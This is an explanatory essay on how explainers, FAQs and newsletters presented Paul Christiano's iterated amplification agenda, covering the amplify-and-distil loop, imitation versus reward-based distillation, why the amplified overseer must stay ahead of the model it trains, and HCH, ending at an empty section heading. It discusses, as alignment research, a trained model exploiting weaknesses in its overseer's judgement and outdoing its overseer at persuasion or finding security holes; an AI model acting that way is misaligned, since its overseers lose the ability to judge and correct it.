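# How explainers, FAQs and newsletters presented Paul Christiano's amplification essays to newcomers

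## Christiano's amplification essays and who explained them

Iterated amplification is a proposed way to train AI systems to do work that no person could do or check alone, while keeping those systems helpful to the people who run them. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher who was working at OpenAI in 2018, developed the idea in many blog posts from the mid-2010s onwards. These posts, called the amplification essays here, also cover related questions, such as what it means for an AI to be aligned with its operator. Many readers first met the ideas in explainers, which are summaries, FAQs, newsletter items and overviews that other people wrote to make the essays understandable.

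### The problem

A machine learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. Christiano and his colleague Dario Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) why this signal can be hard to provide. For some tasks a program can supply it, by counting the score in a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. For most real tasks a person has to supply it, by demonstrating the task or judging the system's attempt. For some tasks a person can do neither. Their examples are designing a complicated transit system and managing every detail of the security of a large computer network.

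This is a safety problem as well as a practical one. A trainer who can't judge the work can still reward whatever looks good, and a capable system may then learn to produce things that look good. Christiano has given the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. The operators can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it, but refusing everything they don't understand gives up much of what the AI could do for them.

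Training a model purely to copy people avoids some of this, since the model should then stay within the range of things people do. But it also stays at roughly their level, and Christiano wants a method that people would use. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Chi Nguyen (2020) reports Christiano's view that a safe system has to solve tasks about as well and as efficiently as any unsafe alternative, because otherwise competitive pressure pushes developers towards the unsafe one.

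Christiano's fairly narrow goal is a capable AI that is trying to do what its operator wants, a property he came to call intent alignment. In a comment on Nguyen's draft, he pointed out that even an AI with this property could contribute to a catastrophe.

### One round of the method

The method starts from something people already trust. At first this is a person, and a little later it is a model that answers small questions about as carefully as the person who trained it would.

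The next step is amplification, which makes a slower, more capable system out of the trusted one. Typically a person consults many copies of the model. In an example from the OpenAI post, the task is to defend a collection of servers and routers. The person splits it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. Copies of the model work on the pieces, perhaps splitting them again, and the person combines the answers. In later rounds a model can also take over the splitting. The process is slow and takes a lot of computation, because one question can lead to many smaller ones, but it should give better answers than the person or any single copy could.

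The next step is distillation, which means training a faster model to do most of what the slow arrangement can do. Descriptions of this step vary a good deal. The new model might imitate the arrangement's answers, or it might produce its own answers and have the arrangement score them. Either way, the result is one model that answers quickly without the many helpers.

That model becomes the trusted one, and the round begins again with copies of it.

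Nguyen explains this with simple arithmetic. Amplification raises a system's ability from *X* to *X + a* but uses more computation. Distillation loses some of the gain, leaving a system with ability *X + a − d* that needs less computation. A round is worth running only if *a* is larger than *d*. With invented numbers, a system at level 10 that gains 5 and loses 3 ends its first round at 12, and a second round with the same gains and losses takes it to 14. Real systems have no such scale, and nothing guarantees that the gains stay the same size from round to round. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) describes the same pattern as two steps forward and one step back.

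In iterated amplification, the overseer that judges the model during training is the amplified system, meaning the person together with all the copies of the model. Newcomers are likely to imagine instead a lone human grading a machine smarter than themselves. Commenting on Nguyen's draft, Christiano described the overseer as a team of human and AI, and added that an unaided human would not understand what the AI was doing at all.

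Christiano's *Preface to the sequence on iterated amplification* (2018) has a compact version. At every point in training, he hoped, the job of overseeing a slightly smarter successor could go to "a team of the smartest agents" trained up to then. "Slightly smarter" can sound as if the pupil has overtaken the teacher. The comparison is with the individual agents, though. The successor should be better than any one member of the team and still weaker than the team as a whole, and Zhu makes the same comparison when he describes the new agent as stronger than the old one but much weaker than its amplified version. If the ordering holds in every round, the overseer keeps ahead of the model it is training, however far both have moved beyond the original human. Christiano expected the person's own part in the overseeing to become minimal by the end. (Carried on without limit, the consulting gives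 HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", Christiano's imagined endless tree of people who answer questions by consulting copies of themselves.)

Christiano and Amodei name two assumptions behind all of this: that a person who can't do the whole task can still see what smaller parts it consists of, and that a person can do very small instances of it, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Safety requires a further assumption, that copies that are each trying to help add up to a team that is trying to help, and that the distilled model inherits this aim from the team.

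In October 2018 the experimental evidence was slight, and Christiano and Amodei said so. They had tried the method on five toy problems in algorithms, including finding the shortest path between two points on a graph. A program stood in for the human, and it could only combine small pieces, such as joining two paths into a longer one. The model never saw the correct answers to the full problems, but it did about as well as a model that learned from those answers directly, as they had hoped. So the method can build a training signal out of small parts when somebody already knows how the parts fit together. Because no people took part, the experiment could not show whether people can divide up a messy real task in this way.

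### How the essays reached readers

Christiano published most of his writing on amplification on his blog, ai-alignment.com. He developed the ideas as he went, much of it in replies to other people's comments. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) describes changing his own picture of the approach after reading recent posts and the discussions around them, and warns that anyone who hasn't read the right posts and comments could easily miss the change. Commenters on Saunders's post also refer to an unpublished Google document by "Dario", presumably Amodei, and one wishes he would publish it so that more people could criticise it.

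Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019) records several terms, including "alignment", that Christiano used in one sense and later in another. Dai had followed the discussions closely, but he explained in a comment that he kept falling back into confusions that somebody had already cleared up for him. After reading one of Christiano's clarifications, he had a strong feeling that he had heard it before, but couldn't remember when.

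In late 2018 Christiano gathered the essays into a sequence, an ordered set of posts, on the AI Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong. He called it *Iterated Amplification* and promised a post every two or three days over the coming weeks. The preface came out on 10 November 2018, and posts were still appearing in February 2019. He recommended the sequence to people who wanted a somewhat detailed understanding and "something more structured than ai-alignment.com". He wrote that it would be easier for readers who knew some machine learning and statistics and had seen other work on AI alignment, but he thought it reasonable to dive in without that background.

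Christiano described iterated amplification as preliminary, "a research program rather than a worked out solution", but he thought it was the most concrete framework then available for aligning powerful machine learning systems with human interests.

Much of the sequence is older than its LessWrong dates suggest. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* first appeared on 19 October 2017, but LessWrong's index page for the topic, *Iterated Amplification*, dates it to 9 January 2019. This matters when comparing explainers with the essays, because a summary from the spring of 2018 may well draw on an essay that the forum dates to 2019.

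*Iterated Amplification* has a preface followed by 22 posts in five parts, which cover the problem, the basic intuitions, the scheme, what still needs doing, and some possible approaches. On the contents page, Christiano calls the part on the scheme the core of the sequence. He opened that part with a summary by Ajeya Cotra, who was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He described the part's first four posts as variants of one idea from different perspectives, and advised readers to concentrate on whichever they found clearest and skim the others. A reader of the official sequence who took that advice could therefore learn the central scheme from Cotra and only skim Christiano's own versions.

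Christiano kept revising his view of amplification after the sequence was complete. In 2021 or later, a reader who had noticed how many of the posts dated from 2018 asked under the preface, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* Christiano replied that he still found it a plausible way to train superhuman systems, but that nobody had fully fleshed it out, the existing versions were each unsatisfactory in some way, and he now saw limits on what models trained this way could do. He had discussed some of those limits before 2018, but had not known then whether they would require small adjustments or a fundamental change. They had since led him to work on a related method, imitative generalisation, which he regarded as continuous with amplification.

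### Two names for one agenda

Christiano's research agenda is called iterated amplification in the OpenAI post, the preface and the title of the sequence. Newcomers are at least as likely to see it called IDA, short for "iterated distillation and amplification". Cotra introduced that name in a March 2018 guest post on Christiano's blog, as her own label for the scheme she was summarising.

The name "iterated distillation and amplification" caught on quickly. Saunders used it in a title by 17 April, about six weeks later. Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, still used the full phrase when answering a question about a related proposal on AXRP (2021), an interview podcast about AI safety research. Christiano wrote "iterated amplification (IDA)" in his reply under the preface, although the shorter name has no word for the D. Nguyen goes further and tells her readers that IDA "stands for Iterated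 Amplification". Rafael Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, gives the long form first and says that people often shorten it. The entry *Iterated amplification* on Issa Rice's reference wiki lists both names, and the abbreviation redirects to it.

This is mostly harmless, but Nguyen points to one real ambiguity. The longer phrase can refer either to Christiano's safety agenda or to a general way of training AI that alternates the two steps for any purpose, safe or not. She uses the abbreviation only for the agenda.

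### The explainers

The table below lists the main explainers in date order, with LessWrong's estimates of their reading times. The interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, is a borderline case because Christiano does the explaining himself. It belongs in the list because newcomers used it in the same way as the others, and because he was answering someone else's questions for a general audience.

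| Explainer | Date | Author's position | Intended reader | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's guest post | March 2018; in the forum sequence from 30 November 2018 | Open Philanthropy | None stated | High-level outline, 6 minutes |
| Saunders's post | 17 April 2018 | Participant in the discussions of Christiano's posts | People with some familiarity with the approach | Essay on the approach's claims and the overseer, 9 minutes |
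| Alignment Newsletter | From April 2018; third issue 23 April | Rohin Shah, alignment researcher | People following alignment research | Regular digest of new work |
| Zhu's FAQ | 1 July 2018 | Supporter of the agenda who had questioned Christiano many times | People with common confusions about it | Questions and answers, 19 minutes |
| 80,000 Hours interview | 2 October 2018 | Christiano himself, with Robert Wiblin asking | Podcast listeners | Long conversation with transcript |
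| Robert Miles's video | By September 2019 | Maker of videos on AI safety | General viewers | Short introduction on video |
| Dai's list | By 7 October 2019 | Frequent commenter on Christiano's blog | People trying to understand the agenda, himself included | Short corrections with links to the original discussions |
| Nguyen's overview | Written summer 2019; published 15 August 2020 | Summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute | All levels of technical expertise | Long overview, 39 minutes |
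| Harth's guide | 15 November 2020 | Author of a LessWrong series on factored cognition | People who found earlier explanations confusing or intimidating | Tutorial, 15 minutes |

The date for Cotra's post comes from *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*, a two-sentence LessWrong recommendation in which habryka (2018) linked to the original on 5 March and called it "very understandable". The interview's date comes from the Effective Altruism Forum's reading list on Christiano. Miles's video can only be dated to September 2019 or earlier, because Nguyen counts it among the main resources and included nothing released after that month. Dai's list appeared no later than 7 October 2019, when the newsletter linked to it.

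Cotra, Saunders and Zhu had all published before the sequence existed, so someone who became curious in the summer of 2018 could read the blog, its comment threads and these three texts. Only Cotra's text set out to introduce the subject from the beginning. Saunders wrote for people who already knew the outline, and Zhu states that his FAQ is not an introduction and sends beginners to Cotra.

Some of the people explaining the essays knew the work much better than others. Zhu had consulted Christiano many times before publishing. Saunders warned that he was summarising what he thought Christiano meant, based on the blog and discussions, and might be mistaken. Nguyen had no background in machine learning, computer science or AI safety when she began, and spent about four weeks on her overview. She had meant to restructure and correct it, but after a year she published it as it was. She said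 she tried to be "wrong rather than vague" so that readers who knew better could see her mistakes.

Harth addressed his guide to anyone who had found the previous two and a half years of explanations confusing, or who had never started because the subject seemed intimidating. He asks only that readers already understand outer alignment, which means giving a model a training signal that matches what its designers want.

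## How explainers described the amplify-and-distil loop

The amplify-and-distil loop is the easiest part of iterated amplification to summarize in a paragraph, so explainers tend to include a short version. Some of these versions left readers believing that distillation means copying, a belief that Christiano's own writing had encouraged. Nguyen presented the scheme as a safer form of self-play, and Christiano corrected her in his comments on her draft. In other short versions, each AI trains a slightly smarter successor. This simplification probably matters most, because it omits the stronger overseer that was supposed to keep the process safe.

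### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Cotra explained the loop by comparing it with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. The program has a neural network that takes a board position and immediately suggests promising moves. Before choosing a move, the program runs a tree search, which tries many possible continuations and uses the network's suggestions to decide which to explore. (Christiano gives a figure of 1,600 search steps in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*.) The search finds better moves than the network would alone, and the program then trains the network to predict the search's result. The next search starts from better suggestions and finds better moves again. In Cotra's terms, the search is the amplification step, and training the network on its results is the distillation step. The process stops improving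 when the network can already predict the search's result.

Cotra then put a person where the tree search had been. In her example a person, H, trains a first model, A[0], to do the work of a personal assistant roughly as H would do it. H then takes on a harder version of the job with many copies of A[0] to help. One copy looks for a good time for the client's team meetings, another decides what to order for lunch, another balances the budget, and H combines the results. Cotra writes this larger system as Amplify(H, A[0]). It takes over from H as the overseer and trains A[1], copies of A[1] then help H to train A[2], and so on. Her pseudocode for the whole scheme is one repeated instruction:

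A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

Christiano had compared amplification to AlphaGo Zero about five months before Cotra did, and had also explained where the comparison breaks down. AlphaGo Zero searches for moves that win the game. A system that searched the same way for actions that achieve some simple goal in the real world would not stay aligned, so he needed a different kind of amplification. He hoped that letting an already well-meaning system "think longer" might work.

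A commenter under the essay pointed out another difference between AlphaGo Zero and amplification. Somebody wins a game of Go even if both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero always gets some information from outside its own predictions. A person consulting copies of a model gets no such outside information. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied and agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense and more likely to be stable. OpenAI made a similar distinction in 2018, explaining that AlphaGo Zero uses a method called expert iteration, which strengthens an existing training signal, whereas iterated amplification has to build its signal up from small tasks.

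The comparison shows clearly why the loop might produce a very capable system, but it is much weaker on why the system would stay helpful. Cotra said openly that each step would have to preserve alignment for the scheme to work, and she called the scheme a template whose two main slots nobody had yet filled in.

### Does distillation mean copying?

In AlphaGo Zero, distillation is close to copying. Christiano describes the network as trained by supervised learning, which means it sees examples with the right answers attached and learns to predict those answers. Here the right answer is whatever the search chose. He describes "the simplest form" of his own scheme in the same way, with a fast model that learns to predict what the slow, amplified system will decide.

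Cotra kept this language. She summarises the core idea as using a model many times inside a larger process and then retraining it "to imitate those better decisions". Her condition for safe distillation is that, given an aligned agent H, narrow and safe techniques can produce a much faster agent that "behaves as H would have behaved", without any misaligned optimisation or loss of important parts of what H values.

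Cotra's summary does leave room for methods other than imitation. She places training techniques on a spectrum from broad to narrow. At the broad end, a model gets an occasional reward based on how satisfied people are with the eventual results, and is free to find its own way there. At the narrow end, it stays close to human judgement. Imitation is narrow, but so is a restricted kind of reinforcement learning in which a person frequently rewards the model for choices that look reasonable in themselves. In her pseudocode, distillation can use any method that is "narrow" and "robust", so a careful reader could have learned that it might involve rewards. But her worked example uses imitation, as does the program she compares it with, and her safety condition sounds like a description of a perfect copy.

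At least one reader took it that way. In the comments under Zhu's FAQ, somebody argued that Christiano's first assistants would already need technology close to uploading, which means running a particular person's mind on a computer. On this argument, a trusted team of fast uploads could perhaps deal with dangerous AI directly, so the later rounds of amplification would hardly be needed. A reader then quoted Cotra's condition as evidence and concluded that every step, including the first, requires a distillation procedure "at least strong enough to upload a human", adding, "Maybe I'm looking at the wrong post?"

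This reading has some basis. If H is a human, and the trained agent has to behave as H would have behaved without losing anything important that H values, then the agent is a working copy of H for most practical purposes. Cotra had also said she was imagining a much more powerful kind of imitation learning than anything available, one that could bring A[0] almost to human level.

Christiano expected the first distilled AI to be better than people at some things and worse at others. A reader commenting on *List of resolved confusions about IDA* had once believed that it would be roughly human-level, but had since learned that it would not be "basically human" in any sense. *My understanding of how IDA works*, a set of notes on Issa Rice's reference wiki, concludes that if the first agent falls short of people in some ways, the distillation step can't be powerful enough to mimic a human. The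 notes raise this as a concern because other descriptions of the scheme do seem to need good imitation later on.

Zhu doesn't start with a copied person either. He imagines a question-answering system with broad knowledge of the world, like a far better Wolfram Alpha. Its developers would limit how long it could reflect on each question, so that its overseer would recognise anything dangerous it did. The uploading argument was therefore a fair inference from one sentence of Cotra's, but it didn't describe the research agenda well.

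Zhu also explains that distillation consists of imitation learning, reinforcement learning in which the amplified system helps to set the reward, and techniques for making the agent robust, such as having a team invent situations that tempt it to misbehave. His imagined questioner then worries that each copy loses small details, so after a hundred rounds the result may have drifted far from the original. Zhu agrees, and says that imitation is mainly there to get the new agent "off the ground", while most of the assurance that it is aligned comes from rewarding it for behaviour that the overseer approves of and from inspecting how it thinks. He calls it a "common misconception" that the whole agenda consists of running an aligned assistant for longer, copying the result and repeating, "much like how AlphaGo Zero improves its policy network". He thinks this describes how the assistants gain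 ability but leaves out what keeps them aligned.

When distillation uses imitation, the overseer, which is the amplified team, has to write the answers that the model copies. With reinforcement learning, the team only has to recognise a good answer when the model produces one. This is easier, but reinforcement learning also rewards the model for finding answers that merely score well.

Wei Dai's 2019 list, meant for confusions that had been resolved, has an entry headed "distill ≈ RL", where RL is reinforcement learning. Dai wrote that summaries often describe the distillation step as supervised learning, but that Christiano and others working on the agenda "usually have RL in mind". A commenter replied that this still confused them, quoting an essay in which Christiano wrote that he would from then on prefer to design schemes around "imitation+RL" rather than either alone. The commenter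 asked whether Christiano had later gone back to plain reinforcement learning, or whether the imitation part was so small that Dai's shorthand was still accurate.

### What Christiano said about it

Christiano answered the same question most directly in a discussion on the Alignment Forum. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, William Saunders (posting as William_S, 2019) wrote that he usually thought of a version that distils by imitation, although Christiano had also talked about using reinforcement learning to maximise the amplified system's approval. Saunders then tried to show that the two versions are largely equivalent.

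His argument goes like this. Call the current model M1 and the amplified version M2. Given a question Y, the aim is to find the answer that M2 would rate highest if somebody asked it "How good is answer X to Y?" In the version he calls imitation, the training process samples several possible answers, asks M2 to rate each one, keeps the best, X\*, and adjusts the model to make X\* more likely. In the reinforcement learning version, the model samples one answer X and training changes the model by an amount proportional to

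M2("How good is answer X to Y?") × ∇ log p(X)

where p(X) is the probability that the model gives to X. A high rating pushes that probability up a lot and a low rating hardly at all. With unlimited computation and perfect distillation, both procedures end up at the answer that M2 rates highest. In practice he expected imitation to learn faster when the human examples are good, and to produce fewer surprises. Reinforcement learning might do better where the examples are poor or difficult to reproduce exactly.

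Rohin Shah and Dai both replied that neither procedure sounded like imitation, since each searches for whatever M2 rates most highly. Shah suggested that imitation would mean asking M2 to answer many questions and training the model on the question-answer pairs. The difference matters in Dai's example, where M2 might limit its search for safety and so give an answer other than the one it would rate highest. A true imitator should reproduce that cautious answer.

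Christiano replied to Shah that reinforcement learning can be used for distillation, and that he usually mentions it as the intended procedure, "except perhaps in the AGZ analogy post". Cotra had built her summary on the same analogy, to AlphaGo Zero (AGZ).

He also pointed out a difference in terminology that explains some of the trouble. Shah had been using "imitation learning" partly for the simplest method, in which a model trains on recorded answers. Christiano normally meant methods that may themselves involve reinforcement learning, such as working out what reward a person seems to be pursuing and then training a model to pursue it. Two people could therefore agree that distillation uses imitation while picturing different algorithms. Explainers also disagree on how to label the Go program's distillation step. Nguyen calls it reinforcement learning, and Christiano calls it supervised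 learning. Both labels are defensible, because the program as a whole learns by winning and losing while the network learns by predicting.

Some later evidence is consistent with Christiano's reply. In his comments on Nguyen's draft, he called maximising the overseer's approval "my preferred approach to distillation". He also funded a project to adapt the supervised system from the 2018 experiment to reinforcement learning, which Möhn's *Farlamp documentation* abbreviates as "ReAmp".

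According to one participant in an email discussion with Christiano and Saunders, Christiano saw a serious problem with pure imitation because the amplified team eventually becomes far more capable than the model that has to copy it. A small model that tries to match an answer as closely as possible may reproduce most of the words but miss the point, unless there is a good definition of "close". The participant had suggested to Christiano that the team could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, and make them harder only while the model keeps up.

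The choice also affects how much one should trust the result, and people disagreed about this. One commenter on Cotra's post thought the imitation version safe and the reward version unsafe, and asked for separate names. To support the first claim, the commenter supposed that A[0] is a rock, which contributes nothing, and that each team consists of one person and two copies of the latest model. Then A[1] imitates one person, A[2] imitates three, A[3] imitates seven, and in general A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. However large *n* becomes, the model only does what some group of people would have done. This argument doesn't apply to the reward version. Dai pointed out to Saunders that if M2 has any weakness as a judge, a long enough search will eventually find an answer that exploits it, and training will then make that answer more likely.

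Saunders agreed about the danger but didn't think imitation avoided it, because the person being imitated is free to search through many answers for the one that M2 rates highest. Telling people to search only a little might help, but nobody had worked out how much searching is safe or how much ability the system would lose.

By 2020 researchers were using separate names, "imitative amplification" and "approval-based amplification", so it was more or less settled that Christiano usually meant reinforcement learning, with the amplified system supplying the reward. It was never settled how much imitation and how much reinforcement learning to use, or whether the reward version is safe. Dai's "distill ≈ RL" is a useful correction, but it leaves out the imitation that Christiano had said he wanted to keep. Zhu's is the most accurate of the short accounts, and it was available from July 2018,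 more than a year before Dai's list.

Cotra emphasised copying, but she was following the simplest version in Christiano's own essay and she named other techniques, so it would be harsh to call her emphasis an error. Christiano doesn't seem to have changed his mind after she wrote, since he described reinforcement learning as what he usually mentioned. The simplification helps readers learn how the loop gains ability, but it misleads them if they use it to judge how hard the first step is or how safe the later ones are.

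### Self-play, and how long the loop takes

Nguyen took a different lesson from AlphaGo Zero. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, she describes the agenda as an attempt to make a safe and powerful version of "so-called self-play methods". In self-play, a program improves by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did.

Christiano replied that his agenda wasn't "particularly related to self-play". He wanted it to compete with all of reinforcement learning, and with deep learning more broadly, and he thought it plausible that imitation would turn out to be the main route to powerful systems. AlphaGo Zero and his scheme both use expert iteration, the alternation between a slow expert and a fast learner, which doesn't require the learner to play against itself. His example was MuZero, a later program that uses the same alternation on single-player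 games. The early examples of expert iteration just happened to be about board games.

The self-play label misleads newcomers by implying an opponent, when a personal assistant that helps to train a better assistant isn't competing with anyone. It also makes Christiano's agenda look narrower than it is. If he were only trying to make one family of game-playing methods safe, his work would matter only if those methods led to powerful AI.

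Nguyen's account of timing is further from the essays. She writes that iteration could take "as long as years, decades or even millennia", or only days, minutes or seconds. Christiano corrected this, saying that iteration should happen in parallel with ordinary machine learning training, "so it takes exactly as long as ML training—no more, no less".

His 2017 essay shows how this could work. The fast model learns to predict the amplified system, which is itself built out of the fast model, so every improvement in one also improves the other. Christiano describes the model as chasing a "moving target". On this picture, the numbered agents are snapshots of one continuous process, and nobody finishes, tests and deploys A[1] before starting on A[2]. Cotra's numbering and Nguyen's formula make the loop much easier to follow, but they also make it easy to imagine a series of separate projects,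 each of which might take any length of time.

The correction also weakens the worry about uploading. If the model and its overseer improve together in small steps, the process need not begin by making the model a complete copy of a human.

A method that added decades to training could never be competitive in the way Christiano wanted, but his answer to Nguyen doesn't mean that the extra work adds nothing to training. Cotra thought it reasonable to expect that the finished agent would need about as much computation to run as any other learned model, because it is just a learned model itself. She left open how much computation the training would take, and said that she hadn't explored what would make it practical.

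Nguyen pictured one AI carrying out both steps on itself and improving until it was the strongest AI possible. Christiano called this "too strong". He hoped that people would use the method whenever they trained a system with deep learning, and he expected many separate systems with narrower abilities. He also found "self-improving" a confusing description. Amplifying and distilling are just programs that call the model, so a developer can run them repeatedly without putting an AI in charge of anything.

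These were errors in Nguyen's understanding, not changes in Christiano's view. They probably did limited harm, because she printed his corrections next to the relevant passages.

### The missing overseer

The shortest definitions leave out more. The iterated amplification tag on LessWrong has a one-sentence description, last edited in July 2020, in which developers start with weak aligned AIs and then use "each new AI to build a slightly smarter and still aligned AI". In October 2024, *What is Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)?*, on the question-and-answer site AI Safety Info, opened with almost the same sentence, except that each new AI is used to "teach" the next one.

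Neither sentence is exactly false, since each new AI does help to make the next. But both leave out the overseeing team in Christiano's preface, so a newcomer will probably picture a single AI supervising a smarter one.

Nguyen's formula shows how much depends on the team. A model again starts at 10, and in each round it gains 5 from amplification and loses 3 from distillation.

| Round | Trusted model | Amplified team | New model | Team's lead over new model | Trusted model's lead over new model |
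|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 12 | +3 | −2 |
| 2 | 12 | 17 | 14 | +3 | −2 |
| 3 | 14 | 19 | 16 | +3 | −2 |

After three rounds the model has gone from 10 to 16. In iterated amplification, the team at 15 supervises the model that reaches 12, the team at 17 supervises the one that reaches 14, and the team at 19 supervises the one that reaches 16, so the overseer is always 3 ahead. On the natural reading of the one-line definitions, the models appear in the same order, but each one supervises the next. The model at 10 supervises the one that reaches 12, which supervises the one that reaches 14, which supervises the one that reaches 16. The overseer is then always 2 behind the model it supervises, when it should be ahead.

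In Nguyen's formula, the overseeing team's lead over the new model equals the amount lost in distillation. This loss slows progress, but it also keeps the overseer ahead. If distillation lost nothing, the new model would match its overseer at 15, which would then have no lead. The overseer would be comfortably ahead if distillation lost all 5 points, but the model would never improve.

The gains could also shrink. If amplification added 5 in the first round, 4 in the second and 3 in the third, with the same loss of 3 each time, the model would go from 10 to 12 to 13 and then stay there. This corresponds to the point at which AlphaGo Zero's network has nothing more to learn from its search.

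A single overall rating doesn't show whether a model is better than the team at a particular skill. Christiano expected the first distilled AI to be better than people at some things and worse at others, and the same could be true of later ones. A model rated 12 overall might still beat a team rated 15 at persuasion or finding security holes, and the team's general lead would then offer little protection. The risk also depends on the method of distillation. A model that only imitates the team has little chance of overtaking it, but one that searches for high-scoring answers could find some that the team would never have thought of and can't properly judge, so the developers would have to make sure the team stays ahead.

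The longer account on AI Safety Info includes the team but wrongly ranks it below the agent it trains. It describes tiers of agents, with people at tier 0. Groups of human experts train a tier-1 agent, and many copies of that agent then train a tier-2 agent. The copies can split up a task that is too hard for one of them. This part is close to Christiano's scheme. But the account also describes each finished agent as better than the experts who trained it, and a later one as better than "the group" that trained it. In the example above, the first new model would have to come out above 15. Distillation would then add ability instead of losing some, and every overseer would end the round weaker than the model it trained. The account explains that the agent might beat any single expert because it learns from many of them, but this doesn't show that it would beat all of them working together.

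One forum commenter, asked for the core idea, gave a short and accurate description of the loop. It starts with an aligned system M, amplifies it into Amp(M), and distils that into a new system "smarter than M but dumber than Amp(M)". From that phrase alone, a reader can tell that Amp(M) is meant to supervise the new system.

### "Model N helps align model N+1"

By late 2025, people were using the name IDA in arguments about current AI models, and the missing overseer had become a practical matter. In one forum discussion about how hard alignment is likely to be, a commenter argued that an aligned model N can help people align model N+1, which can then help with the next. The commenter compared this to a proof by induction, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the first case, and concluded that most of the evidence pointed to "iterated distillation and amplification working".

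Under this plan, model N is more capable than model N+1 for most of the new model's training, the commenter pointed out, because model N+1 starts out untrained. Developers can give model N+1 good values early and maintain them as it becomes more capable. In the numerical example, the model at 12 would be clearly ahead of its successor until the successor reached 12. From 12 to 14, the plan relies on the successor's values not changing. Christiano's team, at 17, would still be ahead at the end.

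In iterated amplification, the new model gets its ability from the amplified team, by copying its answers or learning from its scores, whereas AI companies' models get theirs mostly from more data, more computation and better training methods. Model N can help with the supervision, but it doesn't limit how capable model N+1 becomes, so nothing in the procedure keeps the gap between them small. An Anthropic researcher in the same discussion agreed that this N-to-N+1 approach was the main plan and had a reasonable chance of working, but he worried that each new model would outdo the last by a larger amount. Another participant replied that benchmark-based measures showed a fairly steady gap between successive models. Whether the gap grows matters a great deal for the N-to-N+1 plan, but it would matter less for Christiano's scheme if amplification could be scaled up to match, for instance by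 adding copies or giving them longer to think.

The commenter's main evidence was a "sandwiching" experiment, named for the AI's knowledge falling between that of ordinary people and experts. People without expert knowledge answered difficult questions with help from an AI model, and did better than either the people or the model alone. That is encouraging, but others in the discussion doubted that the experiment tested the right thing. In one task, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The model had access to the whole story, while the people were better at noticing when a passage it quoted didn't support its answer. This way of making up for each other's weaknesses may stop working once the AI is better at nearly everything. The experiment also didn't include a team of copies supervising a more capable successor.

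One person supplied the missing part in a reply, saying that in IDA as people originally meant it, the supervising AIs use more computation and other resources than the AI they supervise. The writer added that the experiment gave little evidence about whether this can work. The original commenter later came closer to this version by proposing to give model N extra time to think when it evaluates model N+1. This is a modest form of amplification, although model N+1 would still get most of its ability elsewhere.

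The wider use of the name has some justification, because Christiano himself has called iterated amplification "a very general framework". He was happy to include recursive reward modelling, a separate proposal in which AI assistants help people to judge the work of other AIs. But even the general framework needs both amplification and distillation. A commenter under Christiano's AlphaGo Zero essay had already noted that if IDA were defined as using all available tools to build stronger and stronger safe AI, it would include putting alignment researchers in a room with a whiteboard. Evidence that one model can help to supervise the next supports that broad idea, but it is much weaker support for Christiano's version, which depends on the amplified overseer.

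## HCH, the imagined tree of consultants

In a real round of amplification, a person consults a limited number of models. HCH is an imagined version in which the consulting has no limit. Christiano defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a short essay he first posted in January 2016. In the essay, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he could consult the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name repeats in the same way, because its last H stands for HCH.

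Christiano thought HCH was the best available way to state precisely what he called "a human's enlightened judgment". But in Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of the essay, he calls it "a pretty problematic model" and adds that there aren't yet many contenders.

### One question in a tree of three levels

Suppose somebody asks Hugh whether a school would save money within ten years by replacing its gas boiler with a heat pump. Every copy of Hugh has the school's bills and a supplier's price list, but only a few minutes to work. Hugh can't do the whole calculation in that time, so he asks three copies for the parts, and two of them ask further copies. With made-up numbers, the tree looks like this:

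| Level | Question | Who asks it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would the heat pump save money within ten years? | The user | Yes, £5,000 |
| 2 | What would it cost to install? | Hugh | £25,000 |
| 2 | What does the boiler cost to run each year? | Hugh | £10,000 |
| 2 | What would the heat pump cost to run each year? | Hugh | £7,000 |
| 3 | How much heat does the school use in a year? | The boiler copy and, separately, the heat pump copy | 100,000 units |
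| 3 | What does a unit of heat from the boiler cost? | The boiler copy | 10p |
| 3 | What would a unit of heat from the heat pump cost? | The heat pump copy | 7p |

The copies pass their answers back up the tree. The boiler copy multiplies 100,000 units by 10p and reports £10,000, and the heat pump copy reports £7,000. Hugh calculates that the heat pump would save £3,000 a year, or £30,000 over ten years, and subtracts the £25,000 installation cost.

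The tree stops at the third level because Hugh can answer those questions directly. One commenter under Christiano's essay couldn't see how the process would ever stop, since a perfect copy of Hugh with the same question should do whatever Hugh did. If Hugh passed the question on, every copy would too, and nobody would do any work. Another commenter replied that the process can finish if Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the rest into easier ones. The first still doubted that this gained anything, because at best it would produce Hugh's own answer sooner. That objection is fair for the boiler question, which Hugh could settle alone in an afternoon, but HCH becomes interesting for questions that would take him thousands of years.

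Circular questions are a harder problem. A commenter imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy gave that answer, every copy would be imitating Hugh correctly, so the result would fit the definition. Christiano agreed that the definition doesn't always specify a single HCH, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

### The weak form and the strong form

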